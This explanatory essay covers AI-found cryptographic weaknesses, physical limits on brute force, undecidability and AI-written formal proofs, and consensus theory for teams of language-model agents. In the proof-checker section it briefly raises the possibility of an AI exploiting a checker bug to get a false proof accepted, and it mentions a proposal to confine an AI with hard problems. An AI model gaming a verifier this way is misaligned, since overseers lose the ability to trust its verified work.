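The same post reports a much less serious attack on AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. The attack works only on a seven-round version of AES-128, which normally has ten rounds. Mythos removed the need to guess among 256 values at one stage, which made the best previous attack 200 to 800 times faster overall. An attacker would still have to obtain encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages under the same key. At a billion a second, that would take more than 10¹⁵ years.

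Public-key systems are more exposed to mathematical attack than shared-key ciphers such as AES. The designer of a shared-key cipher can combine messy operations until no useful structure remains, and can add more rounds for safety. A public-key system needs a mathematical problem that is easy in one direction and hard in the other without a secret key. Only a few such problems are known. The structure that makes the secret key work may also help an attacker, and relatively few people have studied the newer problems in depth. The HAWK attack required only a more thorough use of known mathematical tools.

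Shared-key ciphers aren't all equally safe, though. Mythos also attacked 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best previous attack needed 2⁸⁶ steps, while the new one runs on a desktop computer in under an hour. The attack doesn't affect the full cipher, but it suggests that AES is strong partly because of the exceptional attention it has received.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which use different mathematics. They withheld their methods and planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. The announcement is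 much stronger evidence than the July results were that AI can undermine assumptions people rely on, but outsiders can't yet judge how extensive the weaknesses are.

### Five possible worlds

In 1995 Impagliazzo described five worlds that fit everything then known about computational hardness. All five remain possible. He illustrated them with the schoolteacher who tried to keep the young mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss busy with a hard sum. A superintelligence can take the place of Gauss:

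| World | What the teacher can do | Cryptography that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Nothing: Gauss quickly solves any problem whose answer the teacher can check | One-time pads and similar methods |
| Heuristica | Find a hard problem, but only by working about as long as Gauss needs to solve it | One-time pads and similar methods |
| Pessiland | Easily set hard problems, but not ones with answers the teacher knows | One-time pads and similar methods |
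| Minicrypt | Set hard problems and know their answers | Also shared-key ciphers with short keys, and digital signatures |
| Cryptomania | Agree on a secret with another pupil while Gauss listens | Also public-key encryption |

Algorithmica is the world where P = NP and the algorithms are fast enough to use. A proof of P ≠ NP would rule it out but leave the other four worlds possible, including two where ordinary ciphers are impossible. Adams's proposal to use hard problems to confine an AI therefore requires more than P ≠ NP. It can work only if we live in Minicrypt or Cryptomania, and RSA encryption can be secure only in Cryptomania.

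A proof that P = NP might not put us in Algorithmica either, because the algorithm could be too slow. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Basu and Sabin that almost all cryptography would then be breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice. Breaking one public-key system wouldn't show that we live in Minicrypt, because every possible public-key system would have to fail, and the post-quantum standards rely on different problems from the older ones.

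### Trying every key

An attacker who finds no weakness in a cipher can try all its keys, and physics limits how far that can go. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or 1.16 × 10⁷⁷. If counting through them erases just one bit per step, it takes

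1.16 × 10⁷⁷ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules.

The Sun would need nearly 3 × 10²² years to put out that much energy, about two trillion times the age of the universe. Cooling the computer to the temperature of deep space would reduce the energy only about a hundredfold. These figures cover only the counting, not testing any of the keys.

The same calculation sets a much weaker limit for a 128-bit key. Counting to 2¹²⁸ would take about 10¹⁸ joules, roughly three days of the world's electricity supply. Real computers use far more than Landauer's minimum and must also test each key, so 128-bit keys are safe from brute force today. But that safety depends on current engineering, which a superintelligence might improve.

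Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any calculation reversibly, without erasing its intermediate results. A reversible machine could use much less energy if it ran slowly enough, but it would still have to try the keys. A billion machines that each tried 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about 4 × 10⁴² years to try all 2²⁵⁶.

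Grover's algorithm, from 1996, lets a quantum computer search N possibilities in only about √N steps. Finding a 256-bit key would then take around 2¹²⁸ steps, or about 10²² years at a billion steps a second. A hundred quantum computers sharing the work would finish only ten times sooner than one. Bennett and three colleagues proved that no quantum method can do substantially better than Grover's algorithm if all it can do is test one guess after another.

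This proof has the same limitation as the lower bound on comparison sorting. It applies to attackers who use only the cipher's inputs and outputs, but a real cipher has a published design that an attacker can study. The attack on HAWK succeeded because Mythos found structure in the problem. Long keys and the laws of physics make brute force hopeless even for a superintelligence, but they don't rule out a better attack.

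### Ciphers from undecidable problems

Basing ciphers on undecidable problems, as Zhang proposes, doesn't remove this uncertainty. One candidate is deciding whether an equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution, which is undecidable only because the solution can be any size. A key has a fixed length, so an attacker can still search for it.

One of Zhang's other suggestions has a firmer basis. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and no algorithm can calculate this for every string. If the program must also finish within a set time, an algorithm can find the answer by trying all the short programs. In 2020 Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist if and only if this time-limited version is hard for typical strings. One-way functions exist in Minicrypt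 but not in the three worlds above it in the table. Ordinary ciphers therefore need the time-limited problem to be hard for typical strings, but nobody has proved that it is.

Zhang's sample cipher, which relies on quadratic equations, is less useful than the one-time pad. Its sender and receiver must already share a secret string of n random bits, which they use once to hide a single bit. Used as a one-time pad, that string could hide n bits without any assumption about what an AI can compute.

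## Undecidability and the engineering of reliable machines

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Because of such theorems, some writers doubt that even a superintelligence could fully guarantee that the machines it builds are reliable. Ganguly, for example, links Gödel's incompleteness theorem to recent arguments that absolute guarantees of safety may be unattainable for advanced AI agents. Yet engineers have proved strong guarantees for operating systems and encryption software, and in 2026 AI made such proofs much cheaper. Engineers can prove these guarantees because they choose which program to build, while the theorems limit anyone who must judge every possible program.

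### What the theorems cover

The proof of Turing's theorem takes a few lines. If a program H could always tell whether a given program stops on a given input, someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops on its own text. D runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H's output is therefore wrong when D is run on its own text, so H can't exist. The proof of the time hierarchy theorem uses the same argument with a time limit.

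In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to nearly every question about what programs do. He proved that no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether the outputs it gives for its inputs have a certain property, such as never being negative, unless all programs have that property or none do.

To see why, suppose that a program that never outputs anything lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works with the opposite property.) Let G be a program that has the property. For any program P and input x, we can write a new program that first runs P on x and then does whatever G does. The new program has the property exactly when P stops on x, so an algorithm that could detect the property would solve the halting problem.

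Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as how long it is. It also doesn't cover whether a program stops on a certain input within a million steps, which anyone can settle by running it for that many steps.

Kurt Gödel's theorem of 1931, which Barkley Rosser strengthened in 1936, shows that if a consistent set of axioms is strong enough for basic arithmetic and a program can list them, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms. As Zhang notes, stronger axioms may settle a particular statement, but they will leave others open.

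Some of the open statements are about programs. For example, a program can search through every proof from the standard axioms of set theory and stop if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program runs forever, but the axioms can't prove that it does. Stefan O'Rear fitted such a search into a Turing machine, a very simple model of a computer, with only 748 internal states. So even a small program can behave in a way the axioms can't prove, though engineers rarely need one like this.

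### Programs that come with a proof

Suppose a program has to add up n prices. It keeps a running total, which starts at 0, and a counter k of the prices left, which starts at n. In each round it adds the next price to the total and lowers k by 1. It stops when k reaches 0. A whole number can't keep falling without reaching 0, so the loop stops after n rounds. The answer is also correct, because before and after every round

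total = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ₋ₖ,

which is the sum of the prices so far. This is true at the start, when both sides are 0, and each round keeps it true. When k reaches 0, the right-hand side is the sum of all n prices. The proof covers lists of every length, although on a real computer the engineer must also show that the total never grows too large for the memory that holds it.

Dafny, a programming language designed for such proofs, lets the programmer state the equation as a "loop invariant" and name the falling counter in a "decreases" clause, and software then checks both. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) points out that most developers have never learned the logic that these annotations require.

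Other loops have no obvious counter. One such loop starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it's even or triples it and adds 1 if it's odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 27, the number climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1. The Collatz problem, which mathematicians have studied since the 1930s, is whether the loop stops for every starting number. An engineer who needed this loop could make sure it stops without solving the problem, by adding a counter that ends the loop after 10,000 rounds and reports a failure. The program would then sometimes stop without an answer.

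Real computers also have limited memory, which makes every question about their behavior decidable in principle. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states. If it takes more than 2ᵐ steps without new input, it must have repeated a state, so it will repeat the same cycle forever. But even 300 bits allow 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far too many to run through. Limiting the memory therefore replaces an undecidable problem with one that may take impossibly long to solve, unless someone finds a shorter argument like the one for the prices.

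### From 20 person-years to 102 days

For decades, these proofs were too expensive for most software. The best-known example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. Its developers proved that the 8,700 lines of C code do exactly what their specification requires for every input. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines for each line of code.

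AI is well suited to writing proofs because a small program called a proof checker examines every step, so nobody has to trust the AI. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

Two MIT researchers tested this on xv6, a teaching operating system not designed for verification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, report that the proof took them and their AI agents 102 days, which is less than one person-year even if both researchers worked every day. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of xv6. The agents wrote the proofs, but the researchers designed the overall plan, and their prompts totaled about three times the length of their paper. They also found 11 bugs in xv6, some of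 which could crash it.

Their main theorem limits what the system can show a user. For example, if someone types "echo hello world", the system can reply only with "hello world" or one of a few listed errors, however the work of eight processor cores overlaps and even if the power fails at any moment. A system that never printed anything would also satisfy the theorem, so the researchers ran xv6 to check that it responds.

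In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported results for much more of the software people use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Google already tested these libraries by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned 239 of the test programs into theorems, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains. Each theorem covers every input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

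The work took a few weeks and produced about 180 million lines of proof. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a news report in Russian, adds that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the theorem applies only to the repaired code.

The next month Google DeepMind announced a proof about the encryption in the messaging app Signal. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, put its length at over three million lines. The proof covers a small program built around Signal's core library, not the whole library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists several other exclusions. Like the other results, it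 is much narrower than the phrase "verified software" suggests:

| Software | What the proof shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| xv6 | The system prints only what the specification allows | Whether it ever responds, and whether one process can learn another's data |
| 123 libraries | The test programs exit without a crash, memory error or failed assertion on any input under 64 MB | Wrong answers, other ways of using the libraries, and programs with several threads |
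| Signal | The code for one-to-one chats keeps its main security promises | Group chats, the phone apps, key generation, and leaks through side channels such as timing |

The secrecy of Signal's messages also still depends on unproved assumptions about how hard its ciphers are to break.

The cost of proving software correct has fallen far enough for routine use on some kinds of code. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates that AI-written proofs about encryption software cost a few dollars per line. That figure may not apply to an operating system where many things happen at once, which is harder to reason about than encryption code.

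### Judging other people's code

Rice's theorem directly limits anyone who has to judge arbitrary code. The 2026 results show that this limit often doesn't matter for ordinary software, since Claude proved properties of 123 libraries that other people had written without planning for a proof. But Claude couldn't prove the theorems for some targets, and a failed attempt doesn't show whether the code is faulty or the proof is just hard to find.

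An opponent can deliberately make the task impossible, for example by writing a program that deletes your files if it ever finds a contradiction in set theory. The program is harmless if the axioms are consistent, but in that case no proof from those axioms can show that it is harmless. You can protect yourself by refusing to run it. In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee proposed that whoever supplies a program should also supply a proof of its safety, which the recipient's computer checks before running the code. Rice's theorem still applies, because any checker that always gives an answer and never approves an unsafe program must reject some safe ones. This limitation matters little if you write your own programs, but much more if you have to investigate software that an attacker is already running on your network.

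A neural network of fixed size does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each output, so it is decidable whether any allowed input produces a given output. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that this question is NP-hard for a common type of network. Turing's theorem therefore does not rule out checking a single pass through a network, but the check may take too long, depending on the network.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) uses Turing's result to argue that language models cannot avoid hallucinating, or giving false answers. One of its theorems shows that any program that answers "stops" or "runs forever" to every halting question will get infinitely many wrong. If it got only finitely many wrong, someone could correct it with a finite table of answers and so solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

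This proof is correct but adds little to Turing's theorem. It applies to every program, not just language models, and gives no error rate. A program that erred only on questions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would make infinitely many mistakes, but only 30 in the first billion questions. The proof also assumes that the program answers every question. A model that answered only when it had a checked proof, and otherwise output "I don't know", would leave infinitely many questions unanswered without hallucinating on any of them.

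According to another of their theorems, for any list of models that a program can generate, there is a computable set of correct answers on which every model fails infinitely often. Their proof tests model number k mod (k + 1) on question k, but that remainder is always k, so each model is tested only once. Testing the models in the order 0, then 0 and 1, then 0, 1 and 2, and so on would repair the proof. Even then, the "correct" answers are defined to differ from the models' answers, so the theorem doesn't show how often a model gets real facts wrong.

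### Saying what you mean

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may not describe what anyone wanted. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes researchers asking an AI to translate a false algebraic claim into formal language: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The AI's translation made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

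AI systems often write formal descriptions that are syntactically valid but wrong. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent whose formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements passed the software's checks 89.5% of the time but had the right meaning only 60.5% of the time. In another test, frontier AI systems wrote models of real systems and scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on matching the actual code.

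These failures don't follow from any impossibility theorem, and a more capable AI could reduce them. It could ask people what they want, show them surprising consequences of a draft, or test the specification against existing software. Claude ran a similar test with an interpreter for part of Python. OpenNET reports that the interpreter's results matched the standard version's on 99.95% of 1.7 million random programs, and that the rest were known edge cases. Another remedy is to prove a statement short enough for people to read. Anyone can understand the statement of the "hello world" theorem without reading the 1.6 million lines behind it.

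A proof can only show that a program meets a specification written in formal language, and much of what people want has never been written that way. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to the car's seat, for which no formula exists. A superintelligence could prove that an AI never sends a message without permission if someone defined "message" and "permission" precisely. To prove that the AI is harmless, the superintelligence would first need a definition of harm that people accept.

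### Trusting the checker and the chip

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem does limit the proof checker. It shows that a consistent set of axioms of the kind his first theorem covers can't prove its own consistency. If the checker's axioms contradicted each other, it could accept a proof of anything, and ruling this out takes assumptions that the axioms can't prove. In practice, a bug in the checker is more likely. Keles notes that people now consider whether an AI might have exploited such a bug to get a false proof accepted. Running the proof through several independently written checkers makes this less likely.

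The proof also relies on a mathematical model of the computer. Engineers can reduce what they have to trust by proving theorems about the compiled program, the instructions that the processor runs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains that this removes the need to trust the compiler, which translates the programmer's code into those instructions. Engineers still have to trust the model of the processor. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the official model of the RISC-V processor design and found a bug in it.

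Even a model without bugs can omit something that matters. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that exploits the way processors predict which instructions will come next. The predictions leave traces in the processor's memory cache that can reveal secret data. The affected processors still produced the results their manuals specified, so a proof based on those manuals alone wouldn't have exposed the leak.

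Engineers have to measure a particular chip to find out whether it matches its model, because the chip is a physical object. A superintelligence could design simpler chips and test them more thoroughly, but it couldn't prove that a chip will never fail. It could make failures less harmful by running the same program on several machines, which would then have to agree on an answer even if one of them broke down.

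## Reaching agreement among separate machines

Backup machines help only if the ones that still work agree on what to do. Getting them to agree is called the consensus problem, and an AI that runs as many copies or as a team of agents has it too.

Gopinathan (2026) argues in *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem* that the theorems about consensus limit teams of AI agents however smart the agents are. The theorems do hold for any intelligence, but only under specific assumptions about timing, randomness and faults, which engineers have worked around since the 1980s.

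### Two generals

The simplest of these theorems is about two generals camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may catch. No plan can guarantee that neither general attacks alone and still let them attack together when the messages get through.

To see why, suppose such plans exist, and take the one that needs the fewest messages before an attack. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The other general must therefore attack even if that message is lost, so the plan would work without it. This means the plan with the fewest messages must have none, but a plan without messages can't work if only one general knows the right day.

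This argument holds however clever the generals are, but it rules out only certainty. If each messenger has an independent 90% chance of getting through, one general can send nine with the date and then attack on that date. The chance that all nine fail is one in a billion, though an enemy who guards every path can still catch them all.

### The FLP theorem

Agreement can fail even when every message arrives. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, had in mind databases spread over several machines, which must all record a transaction or all discard it. In their model, two or more machines each start with a 0 or a 1 and exchange messages under these rules:

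- Every message to a working machine eventually arrives, exactly once and unaltered, but it can take arbitrarily long.
- At most one machine may stop, and it gives no warning.
- The machines have no synchronized clocks, and can't tell a stopped machine from a slow one.
- Each machine is deterministic, so its state and the message it receives fully determine its next step.

The theorem shows that every protocol that never lets two machines decide differently and that can end in either 0 or 1 has some run, allowed by these rules, in which no machine ever decides. The machines may have unlimited memory and do any amount of computation between messages, so the theorem covers a superintelligence. According to The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008), the theorem settled a dispute that had gone on for five to ten years.

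The proof assumes that some protocol always reaches a decision, even if one machine stops, and then shows how delays could keep it from ever deciding. The system is undecided if it could still decide on either 0 or 1, depending on when messages arrive.

First, some starting position is undecided, meaning that it could lead to either decision. Suppose three machines decide 0 when their inputs are 000 and 1 when their inputs are 111. Changing one input at a time takes us from 000 to 001 to 011 to 111. If every starting position had a fixed outcome, the outcome would switch somewhere, say between 001 and 011. These differ only in the second machine's input. If that machine stops before it sends anything, the other two receive the same messages in both cases and must make the same decision. So at least one of the two positions is undecided.

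Second, an undecided system can stay undecided. Pick any message m that is waiting for delivery. The proof shows that a hostile scheduler, which controls the delays, can deliver m at some later point and leave the system undecided. Suppose it couldn't. Then there would be two states, separated by a single step s, such that delivering m settles the outcome as 0 in the first state and as 1 in the second. There are two cases:

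- If s and m happen at different machines, their order makes no difference. Doing m and then s leads to the same state as s and then m, but one order has settled on 0 and the other on 1.
- If they happen at the same machine, the scheduler can pause it. The others must eventually decide without it, since it may have stopped. When it resumes, it could process m immediately, which leads to 0, or s and then m, which leads to 1. Whatever the others decided conflicts with one of these.

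Both cases are impossible. The scheduler can therefore cycle through the machines, delivering each one's oldest message at a moment that keeps the system undecided. Every message arrives and no machine crashes, yet none of them ever decides. The possibility of a crash is enough to prevent agreement, because the machines must be ready to continue without one that has gone silent.

This scheduler has to know the state of every machine and time each delivery perfectly, and ordinary network delays aren't coordinated in this way. Fischer and colleagues wrote that their results "do not show that such problems cannot be 'solved' in practice". They also gave a protocol that always reaches a decision if a majority of the machines work at the start and none stops later.

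### Coin flips

Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, answered an early version of the theorem by letting the machines flip coins. His protocol works for N machines if the number that may stop, t, is less than half of N. Each round has three steps:

1. Every machine sends its current value to all the machines and waits for N − t values.
2. If more than N/2 of the values it received are the same, it sends everyone a proposal for that value. Otherwise it sends a blank.
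3. It waits for N − t of these second messages. If more than t of them propose a value, it decides on that value. If at least one does, it adopts the value for the next round. If none does, it flips a coin to choose its next value.

Two machines can't propose different values in the same round, because each value would need support from more than half of the machines. If one machine sees more than t proposals for a value, every other machine sees at least one, since each machine misses at most t messages. They all adopt that value and decide on it by the next round.

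The machines never disagree, and they reach a decision with probability 1, but nobody can say in advance how long it will take. With 21 machines, ten of which may stop, the scheduler can block a decision until all 21 coins match, which happens about once in a million rounds. Ben-Or showed that the average number of rounds doesn't grow with the number of machines, N, if the number of faults is at most proportional to √N.

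Agreement is much faster with a shared coin, which gives every machine the same result. If each round ends in agreement at least half the time, the chance that 20 rounds in a row fail is at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. If the scheduler learns the result too early, it could arrange the deliveries to prevent agreement. *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* describes a strong adversary that sees every past flip but can't predict the next one. Consensus against this adversary is difficult but possible.

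### Timeouts

Engineers more often rely on real networks usually delivering messages promptly. In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988) studied networks where message delay has a limit that nobody knows, or where a known limit holds only from some unknown moment on. Their protocols never produce conflicting decisions, however badly the network performs, and they reach a decision once message delays stay within the limit, though the machines may have to wait through a long outage.

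These agreement protocols also need a minimum number of machines. If f of n machines may crash, a machine can't safely wait for more than n − f replies. Any two groups of n − f machines share at least n − 2f members, and the protocol needs at least one shared member to carry an earlier group's decision to a later group. This requires n ≥ 2f + 1, so tolerating two crashes takes at least five machines.

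Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, separated crash detection from the rest of the protocol. Each machine regularly sends an "I'm alive" message. If one goes quiet for too long, the others add it to a list of suspects. If a suspect turns out to be alive, they take it off the list and wait longer next time.

This failure detector can be wrong infinitely often. With a majority of machines working, consensus requires only that, from some point on, at least one working machine suspects each crashed machine and at least one working machine is not suspected by any other working machine. In practice, these conditions only have to hold long enough for the machines to decide. A detector that keeps making mistakes can delay the decision forever, but can't make two machines decide differently. No detector can guarantee these conditions under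 the FLP theorem's assumptions, because that would make consensus solvable, and the theorem proves it isn't.

Systems built on these ideas are in everyday use. Google's Spanner database uses a consensus protocol called Paxos, and etcd, which stores the settings of many large server clusters, uses one called Raft. DISC (2007), a conference on distributed computing, gave Dwork and colleagues a prize and credited them in the citation with giving practitioners "the right tool for building fault tolerant systems".

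### Traitors and signatures

A machine that stops is easier to deal with than one that sends false messages. A Byzantine fault is a failure in which a participant may behave in any way, including sending conflicting messages. The name comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982). *The Byzantine Generals Problem* describes a commander sending an order to lieutenants, where any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must all follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order.

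Three generals can't guarantee agreement if one may be a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 claims to have received "retreat". If Lieutenant 2 is lying, Lieutenant 1 must obey the loyal commander and attack. But the commander may instead be the traitor and have sent the lieutenants different orders. Lieutenant 1 can't tell these cases apart, so he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat after receiving "retreat". A treacherous commander can therefore make one lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

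The same limit applies to larger groups. If 3f generals could cope with f traitors, three generals could each play the parts of f of them and cope with one traitor, which is impossible. Agreement therefore requires

n ≥ 3f + 1,

and Lamport and colleagues gave a protocol that works with exactly that many. With four generals, the lieutenants tell each other what they heard and take the majority.

Digital signatures relax the limit. If the commander signs each order, a lieutenant can't misreport it, and a commander who signs two different orders is exposed as soon as the lieutenants compare them. The loyal generals can then agree however many traitors there are, although traitors in the majority could still win an ordinary vote. Signatures only help this much if messages arrive within a known time. Dwork and colleagues give the smallest number of machines that can tolerate f faults in each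 case, using other researchers' earlier results where the limit on delay is known:

| Type of fault | Known limit on delay | Limit unknown, or not yet in force |
|---|---|---|
| Machines stop | Any number may stop | 2f + 1 |
| Machines lie but can't forge signatures | Any number may lie | 3f + 1 |
| Machines lie and messages are unsigned | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |

The bottom-right entry in the table follows from the earlier overlap argument. Two groups of n − f machines share at least n − 2f, and up to f of those may be liars. The groups are guaranteed to share an honest machine only if n − 2f is more than f, so n must be more than 3f. To tolerate ten liars, a system needs at least 31 machines. Signatures also depend on the unproved assumption that one-way functions exist.

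### Teams of coding agents

Gopinathan was responding to colleagues who saw no point in designing languages and tools for coordinating agents, because they expected the next generation of models to make them unnecessary. As he describes it, a prompt such as "an app to track recipes" fits many different programs, so agents that each write a part must reach consensus on a single design. For example, if one agent picks a networking library that works in an unusual way, the agent that assembles the app must organize the rest around that choice.

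He then argues that the assumptions of the FLP theorem hold. An agent reads a message only when it finishes its current reasoning or the tool it is running, which may take arbitrarily long. An agent can also crash, for example by starting a program that never stops. He concludes that no team can guarantee that it will both produce correct software and always reach agreement. He has often seen agents get stuck in a loop in which one makes a design decision, another reverses it, and the first changes it back.

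His second argument treats an agent that misunderstands the prompt as a Byzantine fault. He argues that consensus is impossible if more than (n − 1)/3 of the n agents misunderstand the prompt. Natural language is always ambiguous, so better models won't remove the limit.

Two of his statements are inaccurate. He describes FLP as ruling out consensus "in bounded time", but it rules out more than that. Under its rules, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that the machines will ever decide. He also gives the Byzantine condition as n > 3f + 1, which would require five agents to tolerate one traitor. Four are enough. (His fraction, (n − 1)/3, is correct.)

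One stronger objection to applying the theorems at all is that FLP covers only deterministic protocols, and language models usually choose their words partly at random. Random wording doesn't by itself end a dispute, since two agents could keep reversing each other's changes in different words. But the program that runs the agents can flip a coin whenever they disagree, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

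That program can also stop an agent that hasn't replied within, say, ten minutes and give its task to another. Gopinathan mentions partial synchrony as the standard workaround, and suggests letting agents check which of the others are still running, which would act as a failure detector. These remedies fit his view that somebody has to design the coordination, and they count against the idea that agreement is out of reach.

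A team can avoid most of the problem by having one agent choose the design before the others start. Gopinathan objects that a supervisor who merges finished work must still discard some of it when the pieces conflict. This does waste effort, but the FLP theorem is about the possibility that the agents never reach a decision. If the supervisor crashes, the others can use a standard protocol to choose a new one.

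The Byzantine argument is weaker. In networks that deliver messages promptly, the 3f + 1 limit comes from traitors who tell different agents different things. An agent that misreads a prompt usually writes one wrong file, which everyone can see. *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem* (Meiklejohn, 2026) also classes hallucination as a Byzantine fault, because the agent produces wrong output while seeming to work normally. This is reasonable, since Byzantine faults include every kind of error, but the team may not need a protocol built for the worst kind.

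The Byzantine model can also be too optimistic when agents make the same mistakes. Ten agents can tolerate three faults. If each misreads the prompt 10% of the time, independently of the others, four or more will do so only 1.3% of the time. But copies of one model have the same training and may all misread an ambiguous prompt in the same way. In the extreme case, all ten are wrong together 10% of the time. They then agree on the wrong program, and no consensus protocol can detect the error. Gopinathan's own remedy, an outside test, works better here because it can reject faulty work and turn a misunderstanding into a visible failure, which is easier to handle.

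### Experiments with language models

In 2026, two groups of researchers tested whether language models can agree on a number. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) gave each agent a random starting value from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent saw all the proposals, made a new one with a short justification, and voted on whether to stop. The agents succeeded if two thirds voted to stop within 50 rounds and all honest agents then held the same value, which had to be one of the honest agents' starting values.

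Without any traitors, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs, and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. Mentioning that traitors might exist lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Adding one real traitor sharply reduced success. Most failures were timeouts, and the agents rarely stopped on a bad value.

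No impossibility theorem explains these results. Every message arrived on time, and no agent was faulty in the 600 runs. If all the agents had adopted the smallest starting value, they would have agreed after one exchange. These small models didn't find or follow such a rule, but a more capable model might do so easily.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tried giving the agents some help. They used 15 honest agents running an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, and added traitors that tried to prevent agreement. In theory, a good enough protocol can cope with up to seven traitors, because that makes 22 agents in total, and tolerating seven traitors requires at least 3 × 7 + 1 = 22. Without help, the agents often failed with far fewer traitors, and extra rounds didn't reliably improve the results. With six traitors, they failed in all ten trials whether they had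 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

The researchers then added a simple filter from the 1980s. Before an agent sees the proposals, a program sorts them and removes the highest few and the lowest few. The filter worked even when the researchers set it to remove six values from each end, more than the actual number of traitors:

| Traitors | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
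| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten trials, but the difference is large. The filter kept working with more than seven traitors. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that some strategy can defeat any given protocol when there are more than seven. These traitors didn't know about the filter, and they pushed toward the extreme values that it removes. Smarter traitors could propose values inside the honest range.

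Agreeing on a number is also much simpler than agreeing on a design. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) instead has agents answer questions, and measures their accuracy before and after six rounds of discussion. This distinguishes whether the agents agree from whether they are right, which the number games can't do.

### What goes wrong in practice

Many failures in real agent teams are more ordinary. Meiklejohn had two copies of Claude Code working on the same app, and each created a database change numbered 267. The changes were different, but the files had the same name, so the second silently overwrote the first. Database engineers have been preventing such lost updates since the 1970s.

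*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failures among agents that each hold private information, such as delegating a task without using the result or never discovering what another agent can do. Such lists don't always show how often failures happen. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for example, draws only on discussions that ended in a wrong answer. None of these failures follows from a consensus theorem, and better agents or better software could reduce them.

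Some teams can work without consensus. In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 8* (2026), Meiklejohn recommends data structures that merge independent updates and give the same result whatever order the updates arrive in. If a thousand agents search for bugs, each can add its finds to a shared list, and it doesn't matter who reports first. The CALM theorem identifies the tasks that can work this way, which are roughly those where new information adds to earlier conclusions without overturning any.

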